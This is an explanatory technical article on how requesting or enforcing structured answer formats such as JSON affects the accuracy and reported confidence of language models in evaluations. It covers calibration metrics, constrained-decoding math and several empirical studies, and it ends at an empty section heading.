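# How structured answer formats change the probabilities and answers that language models report in evaluations

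## Answer formats, three kinds of probability, and calibration

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To evaluate a model, researchers ask it questions and score its replies. Some evaluations measure knowledge or reasoning, and others look for dangerous capabilities. In every evaluation, researchers must choose an answer format, which is the form a reply should take. A format effect is a difference in a measured result when only the answer format changes.

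An evaluator can ask a model "Did the Ottoman Empire enter the First World War before Italy did?" and request the answer in different formats. In ordinary prose, the model might reply that it did, since the Ottomans joined in the autumn of 1914 and Italy in May 1915. If the evaluator asks for one value from a list (yes, no or unsure), the whole reply is "yes". If the evaluator asks for a data record with a slot for the answer and a slot for a confidence from 0 to 100, the reply might be `{"answer": "yes", "confidence": 90}`.

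Free-text elicitation means letting the model answer in prose and then extracting the answer. An enumerated field accepts only values from a fixed list, and a typed field accepts only one kind of value, such as an integer from 0 to 100. The record above has one of each, written in JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values. These replies all amount to "yes", but they carry different information. The prose gives dates that a reader can check but no confidence figure, while the record gives a figure without reasons. The same model might not have given 90 if asked to write a sentence stating its confidence.

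### Asking for a form and enforcing it

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) follows each of its 200 multiple-choice questions with an instruction to reply with a valid JSON object containing two keys, "answer" and "probability". The prompt defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options, and it includes a sample record. This is a format request, meaning an instruction in the prompt that is not enforced, so a model can still reply with a paragraph.

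In schema enforcement, also called constrained decoding, software blocks every token that would break the required format as the model generates its answer. Evaluators usually combine enforcement with a request for the format in the prompt, which makes it easy to attribute the effects of one to the other. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) kept the prompt constant and switched only enforcement on or off, so that they could distinguish the harm caused by the request from that caused by enforcement.

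Product names make the distinction even less clear. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs*, the older "JSON mode" and the newer Structured Outputs both produce valid JSON, but only the newer feature ensures that the reply follows the schema, meaning the specified fields and types. A reply in JSON mode could therefore parse correctly and still contain the word "high" where the evaluator wanted an integer. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists invalid syntax, missing fields and inconsistent data types among the faults that occur without enforcement, even with careful prompting. Enforcement removes these faults, but a valid record can still contain a wrong answer or a silly confidence value.

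### Why evaluators fix the form

The usual reason for requiring a structured format is to make answers easier to parse. *Structured Output*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, gives the example of asking a model for the red, green and blue values of a colour. A model can write the three numbers in many ways, and the page calls parsing them all in the scorer potentially "laborious and error prone", whereas with a schema the scorer receives three integers.

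Parsing errors can create a false format effect. Lee and colleagues first scored answers to 500 competition mathematics problems with extraction rules and symbolic normalisation. The rules repeatedly missed correct answers inside different kinds of markup, which made structured formats look more harmful than they were. The researchers then switched to a grader (a model that scores another model's output) that compared each reply with the reference answer.

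Fixed fields also make results comparable and scoring automatic. ffrench-Constant and colleagues could put fifteen models and one human volunteer on the same scale because each gave a letter and a number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the standard calibration measures need only a confidence score and a judgment of whether the answer was correct for each question. With a two-field record, a program can read the confidence score directly and check the answer against the answer key.

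Prose answers can be scored automatically, at least when they are short. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions with a single answer each, and used a ChatGPT grader to sort the replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. They read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two. This method adds a second model to the measurement, and any errors that model makes on harder material will affect the results.

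### Stated probability, token probability and sampled frequency

An evaluator can use three kinds of probability to judge how confident a model is. A stated probability is a number the model writes in its answer, like the 90 in the record above. A token probability is the probability the model assigns internally to a possible next piece of text. For example, "yes" might have a probability of 0.97 at the point where the record needs its answer. A sampled frequency is the share of runs that give a particular answer when the evaluator asks the same question many times.

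For an answer $y$ of several tokens after a prompt $x$, the internal probability is a product,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

in which each factor depends on everything before it. Long answers get small products, so researchers often take the geometric mean of the factors instead.

When the answer is a single token at the start of the reply, its token probability should be close to its sampled frequency, provided that the software draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) relies on this approximation but notes that the first token may belong to a preliminary comment, in which case its probability is not the probability of an answer.

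Even for a die roll, the frequency of a model's answer, its token probability and the probability the model describes can differ widely. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to roll a six-sided die and respond only with the result, five times with a plain wording and five times with the word "fair" added. DeepSeek-Chat answered 4 in all ten runs, a sampled frequency of 1.00. The mean token probability of its reply was 0.3 under the plain wording and 0.593 with "fair". In its explanations, the model described the correct distribution, which gives each face a probability of 0.167. Ten draws made according to those token probabilities would all come up 4 less than once in a thousand attempts, so something else, perhaps the provider's sampling settings, probably shaped the output.

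GPT-4.1 also gave ten 4s, but with token probabilities of 0.96 and 0.924. At those values, a run of ten should happen a little more than half the time, so the token probability and the sampled frequency agree as well as ten samples can show. The verbal account differs from both and is the correct one.

Stated confidence can be less reliable than token probability. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on the same questions and found that mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above mean token probability and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Wei and colleagues compared stated confidence with sampled frequency over 100 repetitions of each question. The 2024 models consistently overstated their confidence, while the frequency of the most common answer from OpenAI's o1-preview roughly equalled its accuracy.

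Token probability has its own problem, because the same answer can get different values depending on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, fixed the answers of five open models on four question sets and changed only the text before each answer. The mean token score (the geometric mean described above) was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers also changed, so no simple rescaling would remove the difference. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction and little from the position of the answer. A format request is also text before the answer, so comparing formats by token probability will mix this sensitivity with whatever the comparison is meant to measure.

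### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and the share of cases that turn out true. Formally, a model is calibrated if

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that it gives. The definition also works for token probabilities and sampled frequencies, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can be well calibrated on one signal and badly on another, so a report has to name the signal.

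Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its general level. The standard example of perfect calibration without discrimination is a model that always reports 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time. Its confidence is useless for finding the errors. *CALIBER* (2026) calls calibration "absolute calibration" and discrimination "failure prediction".

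Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

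$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. If answers of a certain kind are right with probability $q$ and the model gives $p$ for them, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term is zero only when $p = q$, so honest reporting minimises the score. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term depends on how uncertain the answers are. The Brier score therefore reflects both calibration and discrimination, as *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) notes.

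AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. With confidence $s^+$ for the right answer and $s^-$ for the wrong one, and with ties counting half,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-).$$

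A value of 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect separation.

### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It reports 95% confidence in 60 of its answers, and 51 of those are right. It reports 80% confidence in the other 40, and 28 of those are right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 9 | 85% | 10 points |
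| 80% | 40 | 28 | 12 | 70% | 10 points |

With one bin per stated value, ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.10$. In the Brier score, the answers at 95% contribute $51 \times 0.05^2 + 9 \times 0.95^2 = 8.25$ and those at 80% contribute $28 \times 0.20^2 + 12 \times 0.80^2 = 8.80$. Dividing the sum by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.1705.

For AUROC, there are $79 \times 21 = 1{,}659$ pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in $51 \times 12 = 612$ of them, and 795 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is $(612 + 397.5)/1{,}659$, or about 0.61. Nearly half the pairs are ties because the model uses only two confidence values. The models that Dai and Wang (2026) tested in *Beyond 0–100* also relied on few values, with three values covering at least 78% of each model's replies on a 0 to 100 scale.

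Lowering every stated value by ten percentage points, to 85% and 70%, reduces ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.1605. AUROC stays at 0.61 because the order of the answers hasn't changed. Miscalibration thus accounted for only 0.01 of the original Brier score. If the model instead gives 79%, its overall accuracy, for every answer, ECE is again zero, but AUROC drops to 0.5 because the confidence no longer separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The Brier score is 0.1659, which is still better than the original.

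ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. If 36 of the 40 answers at 80% had been right, that group would have been underconfident by ten points and the other group overconfident by ten. Separate bins would still give an ECE of 0.10, but a single bin for everything above 50% would give 0.02 because the errors would partly cancel.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured Brier scores from 0.103 (Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to 0.367 (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). A random guesser among four options who always states 25% confidence can expect 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse. The invented model, which is right 79 times in 100, does only slightly better than that guesser. The benchmark scores refusals and unreadable replies as random answers at 25% confidence, because leaving them out would improve the scores of models that refuse the hard questions. An unreadable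 reply therefore scores 0.1875 on average, which is lower than the average score of each of those five models.

ECE's dependence on accuracy also complicates comparisons between formats. If a new format caused the invented model to miss five of the 51 questions it had answered correctly at 95%, but left every stated probability unchanged, ECE would rise from 0.10 to 0.15. The model would be worse calibrated even though its confidence had not changed. Kim and Kang recommend a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE. In this case, the evaluator would also need the accuracy under each format to see where the extra 0.05 came from.

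## How schema enforcement changes a probability distribution

Schema enforcement acts after the model has computed its token probabilities and before the software picks a token. For a single token, it divides the probability of each allowed token by the total probability of all allowed tokens. The effect is more complicated when a valid answer takes several tokens, or when the model could have given the same answer in other words.

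### One generation step

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software normally draws the next token from these probabilities or takes the most probable one. To enforce a schema, it first checks a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a parser that takes the grammar and the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next. The software then sets the probability of every other token to zero, a step called masking, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

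Let $p(v \mid w_{<t})$ be the model's probability for token $v$ after the text $w_{<t}$, and let $A_t$ be the set of valid next tokens. The new probability of a valid token is

$$q(v \mid w_{<t}) = \frac{p(v \mid w_{<t})}{\alpha_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = \sum_{u \in A_t} p(u \mid w_{<t}).$$

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls $\alpha_t$ the feasible mass. Masking changes almost nothing when the feasible mass is close to 1, but when it is close to 0, the software chooses among tokens that the model would hardly ever produce. In a toy example from the paper, the feasible mass stays below 0.53 throughout and is near zero for the early tokens.

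Schema enforcement divides the probability of every valid token by the same number, so the ratios between those probabilities stay the same. Each forced token becomes part of the model's input for the next step. A run of improbable tokens therefore creates an unlikely context, which can also shift later probabilities.

### A forced yes or no

Suppose a field accepts only "yes" or "no", and the model's own probabilities at that point are 0.05 for "yes", 0.02 for "no" and 0.93 for everything else. The feasible mass is 0.07, so enforcement gives

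$$q(\text{yes}) = \frac{0.05}{0.07} \approx 0.71, \qquad q(\text{no}) = \frac{0.02}{0.07} \approx 0.29.$$

A model that started with 0.70 for "yes" and 0.28 for "no" would end up with the same two numbers after rescaling, even though the two labels held 98% of the probability before masking, compared with 7% in the original case. An evaluator who sees only the rescaled values can't tell the two cases apart.

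The remaining 0.93 of the probability could belong to the first word of a prose answer, a capitalised "Yes", the start of "It depends", or a refusal. Some of those replies would eventually have amounted to a yes or a no, but not necessarily in the ratio 5 to 2, so 0.71 is not an estimate of how often the model would say yes in free text.

The same problem arises without token blocking when evaluators compare only the probabilities of the option letters at the first token of a reply, as they sometimes do. This amounts to masking by hand. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared this method with the answers that instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) then wrote, and concluded that the first-token method "heavily misrepresents the text output". On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2% by first token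 and 50.8% by written answer, while Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 scored 53.2% and 53.6%. These are old, small models, and the size of the mismatch varied widely even between them.

*The Silent Vote* (2026) calls the effect of rescaling "Renormalization Bias" and identifies it as a significant driver of overconfidence. Rescaling can only raise a probability, because it divides by a number below 1. But 0.71 is too high only if such answers are correct less than 71% of the time. The 0.71 is also a token probability, and a confidence of 90 that the model writes in the next field need not reflect it.

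Adding an "unsure" option recovers some of the lost information. If 0.03 of the missing 0.93 was on the token "unsure", the three labels now total 0.10 and rescale to 0.50 for "yes", 0.20 for "no" and 0.30 for "unsure". The other 0.90 is still lost, including any doubt the model would have expressed as "It depends" and any refusal. In practice the evaluator would also mention the new option in the prompt, which changes the model's probabilities before masking. The same applies to a no-preference option offered to a grader.

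There is some evidence that forced choices behave as if a share for doubt had dropped out. *Jev thinks "I don't know'', but doesn't say it* (2026) compares answers on a scale from completely false to completely true with answers to a binary true-or-false question. If the shares for true, uncertain and false are $\pi_T$, $\pi_U$ and $\pi_F$, dropping the uncertain share predicts

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{\pi_T}{\pi_T + \pi_F}.$$

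Shares of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 would become a 75% probability of "true". This rule accounted for about 83% of the variance in the binary probabilities ($R^2 = 0.834$). But the uncertain share is a modelled quantity, so the fit is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Valid tokens and valid answers

A different distortion appears when an answer has more than one token. Suppose the only allowed strings are A1 and B1. The model generates A first with probability 0.6 and B first with probability 0.4. The probability that 1 comes next is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B.

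| String | Model's own probability | Token-by-token masking | Conditioning on a valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| B1 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Anything else | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

Both letters can begin a valid string, so the parser blocks neither and the software picks A 60% of the time. After either letter, only 1 is valid, and rescaling raises its probability to 100%. The 90% chance that the model would have left the format after A does not affect the result.

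The direct way to condition on a valid whole answer is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards any invalid output. Out of 100 attempts, about 6 would be A1, 36 would be B1 and 58 would be discarded, so B1 would make up 36 of the 42 valid answers. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token, doesn't help, because masking then returns A1 every time, although B1 is six times as probable under the model.

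In general, masking divides a string's own probability by the feasible mass at every step:

$$q(w) = \frac{p(w)}{\prod_t \alpha_t}.$$

*AdapTrack* (2025) derives the same result as a ratio between two valid strings. In this example, A1's probability is divided by 0.1 and B1's by 0.9, so A1's rises tenfold and B1's by only about 11%. Masking can also make one valid string more likely than another when the model gave them equal probability. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) considers a model that writes three random binary digits, under a rule that exactly one must be 1. The strings 001, 010 and 100 should each have probability 1/3. Masking gives 100 a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, because 100 is the only valid string that starts with 1. A list of labels has the same structure when some of them share a first token.

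*Constrained Decoding* (2026) claims that constraining the answer generally improves it when the preceding reasoning is held fixed. This example is consistent with that claim, because no divisor exceeds 1 and masking therefore never lowers the probability of a valid string. If B1 is the correct answer, its probability rises from 0.36 to 0.40, and an evaluator who counts invalid replies as wrong will see an improvement, even though the probability of the wrong answer rises from 0.06 to 0.60.

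Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that masking and conditioning give the same distribution if and only if every valid next token leaves the same probability of finishing with a valid string. A field that ends as soon as the model writes "yes" or "no" meets this condition. A JSON field may not, because a closing quotation mark has to follow the answer, and the model might be more likely to add a comma and a qualification after "yes" than after "no".

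Nie and colleagues also measured the gap on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using small JSON formats whose valid strings they could list in full. In one format, a status record with three possible values, conditioning on a valid record gave "error" a probability of 8.8%, while sampling with masking produced it 26.8% of the time. In another format with four valid strings, one type had 1.7% of the probability under conditioning and 43.8% under masking. Across five formats, masking put between 17% and 68% of the probability on the wrong strings. The formats had fixed spacing and no free-text fields, so these figures may not carry over to ordinary records, but an enumerated field in an evaluation is much like the status record.

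### Grammar-aligned decoding

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that constrained generation should match the model's own distribution, conditioned on the whole answer being valid. In one demonstration, the grammar accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string starting with 1. Mixtral-8x7B was asked for a binary string ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time when unconstrained but only 30% of the time with masking. The model chose 0 as the first digit about half the time, which left 00000 as the only valid string.

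To sample from the target one token at a time, the software has to weight each token by what could follow it:

$$Q(v \mid w_{<t}) \propto p(v \mid w_{<t})\, c(w_{<t}v).$$

The factor $c$, called the expected future grammaticality, is the probability that the unconstrained model would complete a valid string. In the example with A and B, $c$ is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. The weights are $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$ and $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$, which rescale to the correct probabilities of 0.14 and 0.86. Ordinary masking replaces $c$ with 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however improbable.

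Computing $c$ is difficult because it is a sum over all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. Dynamic programming can break such a sum into small reusable parts for simpler probability models, but not for language models, because each probability depends on the entire preceding text. Nie and colleagues prove that the exact calculation is #P-hard for general context-free grammars (those that allow nesting, as JSON does), which means it is at least as hard as any counting problem in the class #P. This holds even if the model's probabilities don't depend on context. Rejection sampling avoids the calculation but becomes impractically slow when nearly all unconstrained outputs are invalid.

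The problem is avoidable when the list of valid answers is short. For a field with three labels, an evaluator with access to token probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of each complete label, then divide each result by the sum of all three. Nie and colleagues did the equivalent for formats with up to 2,000 valid strings, and the gap shrank to within rounding error.

For larger grammars, Park and colleagues introduced ASAp, an algorithm that starts as ordinary masking. After each sample, it records how much probability the masked tokens held and lowers its estimate of $c$ along that path, so later samples come closer to the target. The team drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 problems in program synthesis and sentence parsing. On the two program-synthesis sets, ASAp's total squared error was at most a little over half that of masking. Matching the model's own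 distribution improves answers only when that distribution favours good ones, and ASAp had no strong effect on the number of problems solved. On one problem it returned 1,588 correct programs, compared with 12 for masking. On another, where it converged slowly, it returned 69, compared with 363 for masking.

Later work has tried to reduce the computation the correction requires. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approaches a target distribution by repeatedly revising a sample. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model in advance to predict $c$ from the parser's state. On bit-vector and database-query grammars, its outputs were on average four to five times closer to the target than masking's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and roughly ten times closer than ASAp's.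 ASAp therefore appears to have done worse than plain masking in these tests, even though it is guaranteed to converge eventually. The learned correction took at most 1.25 times as long as masking.

Even exact grammar-aligned decoding would leave the forced yes/no case at 0.71 and 0.29, provided that each label ends the answer. It corrects the relative probabilities of the valid answers but doesn't account for the discarded 0.93. There is also little accuracy to recover, since Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss they measured to the format request.

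### Several wordings of one answer

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) points out that different wordings of one answer compete for a finite amount of probability. If a model splits its probability between "computer" and "PC", and only "computer" is on the list of answer options, the answer looks less probable than it is.

In the yes/no example, suppose the missing 0.93 included 0.04 for capitalised "Yes" and 0.10 for capitalised "No". Adding these to the lower-case labels gives 0.09 for yes and 0.12 for no, or 43% and 57% after rescaling. The field contained 71% and 29%, so counting only the lower-case labels reversed the answer.

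*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition by adding up, over all the listed answers $\ell$, the probability that belongs to synonyms:

$$\mathrm{SFC} = \sum_{\ell} \bigl(P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)\bigr),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $G_\ell$ is the set of wordings equivalent to $\ell$, including $\ell$ itself. The paper also gives a simple safety check. If the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers, competition can't change which one wins. With 0.70 for "yes", 0.28 for "no" and 0.02 elsewhere, the gap is 0.42 and the winner is safe. With 0.05, 0.02 and 0.93 it isn't.

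Holtzman and colleagues reweight each option by how probable it already was in the context of the task, so that common words get no advantage. *The Silent Vote* instead adds up the probabilities of related wordings. Listing the labels in the prompt is easier and moves probability onto the accepted wording, but that shift does not always make the answers more accurate, according to the 2023 paper.

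### Eleven open models answering in JSON

In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) looked for these effects in eleven open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Five were base models, trained only to continue text, and six were instruction-tuned. The main task was SQuAD, in which a model answers a question about a passage. A reply counted as correct if it contained the right span of text. The enforced format was a JSON object with one "answer" field. The models generated all answers at temperature zero.

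| Model family | Base, free text | Base, enforced JSON | Tuned, free text | Tuned, enforced JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 42.5% | 59.6% | 75.1% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek | 75.9% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 75.4% | 58.1% | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.7% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 73.7% |
| OLMo-7B | 72.0% | 38.0% | 59.4% | 50.6% |
| Phi-3 | – | – | 72.8% | 63.2% |

Schall and de Melo conclude that base models often benefit from enforcement, while instruction-tuned models frequently get worse on generation tasks. The evidence is strong for the tuned models, all six of which lost accuracy on SQuAD and did worse on IFEval, a test of following instructions. It is weaker for the base models, since only two of the five improved on SQuAD and only two on IFEval's strict score for individual instructions. On a biography task, enforcement took the base Llama model from 0% to 35.3%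 of the requested details, but this looks more like help with producing an answer at all than better knowledge.

Results on MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, were mostly steadier. In these tests, Schall and de Melo placed the opening of a JSON record before the answer and compared the likelihoods of the options. The results therefore show the effect of a JSON context, not of masking during generation.

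To explain the losses, the researchers examined SQuAD questions that a model answered correctly in free text but incorrectly in JSON. They compared the log probability of the first answer token in free text with that of the first token inside the JSON answer field. They report significantly lower log probabilities under enforcement and infer that the grammar blocks the natural phrases a model would most likely generate, leaving it with less probable alternatives.

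That fits the account of feasible mass, but the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. Every JSON answer in the sample was wrong, and models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, whatever the format. The two tokens also aren't directly comparable, since a high probability for an opening "The" reflects confidence about phrasing rather than about the answer. Confidence also doesn't seem to drop for every model. If the published chart follows the order of its legend, four of the eleven models appear to be more confident under enforcement. A cleaner test would compare the same answer token in both formats and include questions that the model got right in both.

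The effect of enforcement depends on the prompt. In a separate experiment in the same study, Schall and de Melo kept the JSON grammar but replaced the prompt written for JSON with the one for free text. Accuracy fell from 71.5% to 4.6% for the base Mistral model and from 53.3% to 4.8% for the base DeepSeek model. It fell only slightly for the tuned Llama model, from 72.7% to 71.5%, and rose for Phi-3, from 63.2% to 70.0%.

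## Whether a required format changes how often models are right

Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether requesting a format or enforcing it lowers accuracy more, and some have found that accuracy doesn't drop.

### The dispute that began in 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five models under three levels of restriction. The strictest was JSON mode, the next only requested the format in the prompt, and the loosest let the model answer in prose and convert its answer afterwards. Accuracy on reasoning tasks mostly fell as the restrictions tightened, but classification tasks did not follow this pattern. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, did much better in JSON mode when choosing among 49 medical diagnoses. The researchers suggested that limiting the possible answers prevents errors in choosing one.

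Some of the reasoning losses came from the order of the fields in the reply. One task asks the model to join the last letters of several words. In JSON mode, every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply to this task put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model gave its answer before writing out any reasoning.

Parsing errors were another problem. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, adding a specific schema to the JSON request lowered Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy from 87.0% to 23.4%. The paper reports a 60% parsing error rate for the model's JSON replies there, which is nearly as large as the drop. Tam and colleagues argue that parsing is not the main cause overall, because Llama 3 8B showed a 38-point gap on the last-letter task with parsing errors below 0.2%.

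Kurt disputed the findings in *Say What You Mean*, published in November 2024 on the blog of .txt, which sells structured-generation software. According to Castillo, in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Kurt attributed the Llama results mostly to poor prompting, unfair comparisons and improper use of a language model as the parser. Castillo found the rebuttal compelling but still concluded that structured outputs can hurt performance.

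### Ten models with the prompt held fixed

Lee and colleagues tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing. They used four formats: JSON, XML (which puts tags around each part), Markdown (which uses headings) and the typesetting language LaTeX. Each model answered in free text, then with a prompt requesting the format, and then with the same prompt and the format enforced. The required formats had a place for reasoning before the answer. On the reasoning tasks, a correct answer counted even if the reply broke the format.

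For the six open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was already present with the request alone. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%.

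The 3.9-point figure comes from prompts that showed both the grammar and worked examples. The table below averages over all the format prompts and the three reasoning tasks, and shows changes from free text in percentage points.

| Model | Free text | Request only | Request and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
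| OLMo3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron3-Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Three of the four closed models lost no accuracy on average from the request. The exception, GPT-5-nano, is the oldest of them. The researchers acknowledge that four models from three providers are too few to show that closed models in general keep their accuracy under such a request.

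GPT-5.4-nano's loss under enforcement came from the formats other than JSON. Its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59.4 points when XML was enforced, but by only 2.7 points when XML was requested but not enforced. Its replies under enforcement were short and often contained a placeholder instead of an answer, such as a statement that it would proceed to solve the problem. With the same XML prompt and grammar, GPT-5-nano scored 86.7% and the newer model scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues think that OpenAI probably optimised the newer model's structured-output training for JSON. The average loss of 1.6 points from enforcement is a poor guide to how a particular model will perform with an unusual grammar.

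Required formats also improved accuracy in some cases, especially on the logic puzzles. GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast made reasoning errors in free text that they avoided when they filled in a template. OLMo3.1-32B improved because a required reasoning field prevented it from guessing with no reasoning, which it did in 16% of its free-text replies to the puzzles. Enforcing a format in software could also reduce the loss from requesting it. Nemotron3-Nano lost 24.7 points on mathematics when the prompt requested LaTeX, but 4.2 when the software also enforced it.

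LaTeX was the only required format in the writing test. A grader rated five models' LaTeX texts 4.8 to 15.7 points lower than their free-form texts. Removing the markup before grading barely changed the scores, so the writing itself was worse.

Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, found that enforcing the format also had a small effect on the variety of answers, a measure unrelated to accuracy. Enforcement reduced variety by only 0.03 bits beyond the effect of requesting the format.

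### Larger losses from enforcement

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models small enough to run on a phone or laptop (0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters) on 1,000 generated problems each, covering arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Enforcing a schema instead of only requesting JSON raised the share of valid records from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of valid records with a wrong answer rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

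The enforced schema had room only for an answer. Accuracy on two-step arithmetic dropped from 32.2% to 5.3% under enforcement. When JSON was requested but not enforced, only a third of the replies on this task followed the schema, and some of the others may have included intermediate steps, which the enforced schema did not allow. On true-or-false logic, which needs fewer steps, accuracy fell by only 3.5 points.

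Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 20 points of accuracy when the JSON format was enforced, and the larger Qwen2.5-3B still lost 15.3. SmolLM2-1.7B improved because its replies were so poor when it was only asked for JSON.

Ray also had Qwen2.5-1.5B fill in calendar records from 200 meeting requests. Every record was valid with or without enforcement, but the share with the right details was 91.5% without it and 48.0% with it. One record listed 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. All 104 incorrect records under enforcement had the wrong duration, and 102 had no other error. This looks more like a fault in how the model wrote one integer under this grammar than a general loss of ability. It is still a serious problem for evaluators, because a typed probability field also holds an integer, and a validity check would accept a wrong one.

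"The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request", a chapter in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026), reports the accuracy of three open models on 200 GSM8K problems, with five random seeds.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
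| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

The claim in the title depends mainly on Llama's result. The average loss across the three models is 10.3 points, but it falls to 2.8 without Llama. Verma describes the gpt-oss result as noisy, and Qwen's loss of 1.2 points is close to the average that Lee and colleagues measured. The experiment does show that enforcing a format can greatly reduce a particular model's accuracy on a particular task.

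### Model size and task difficulty

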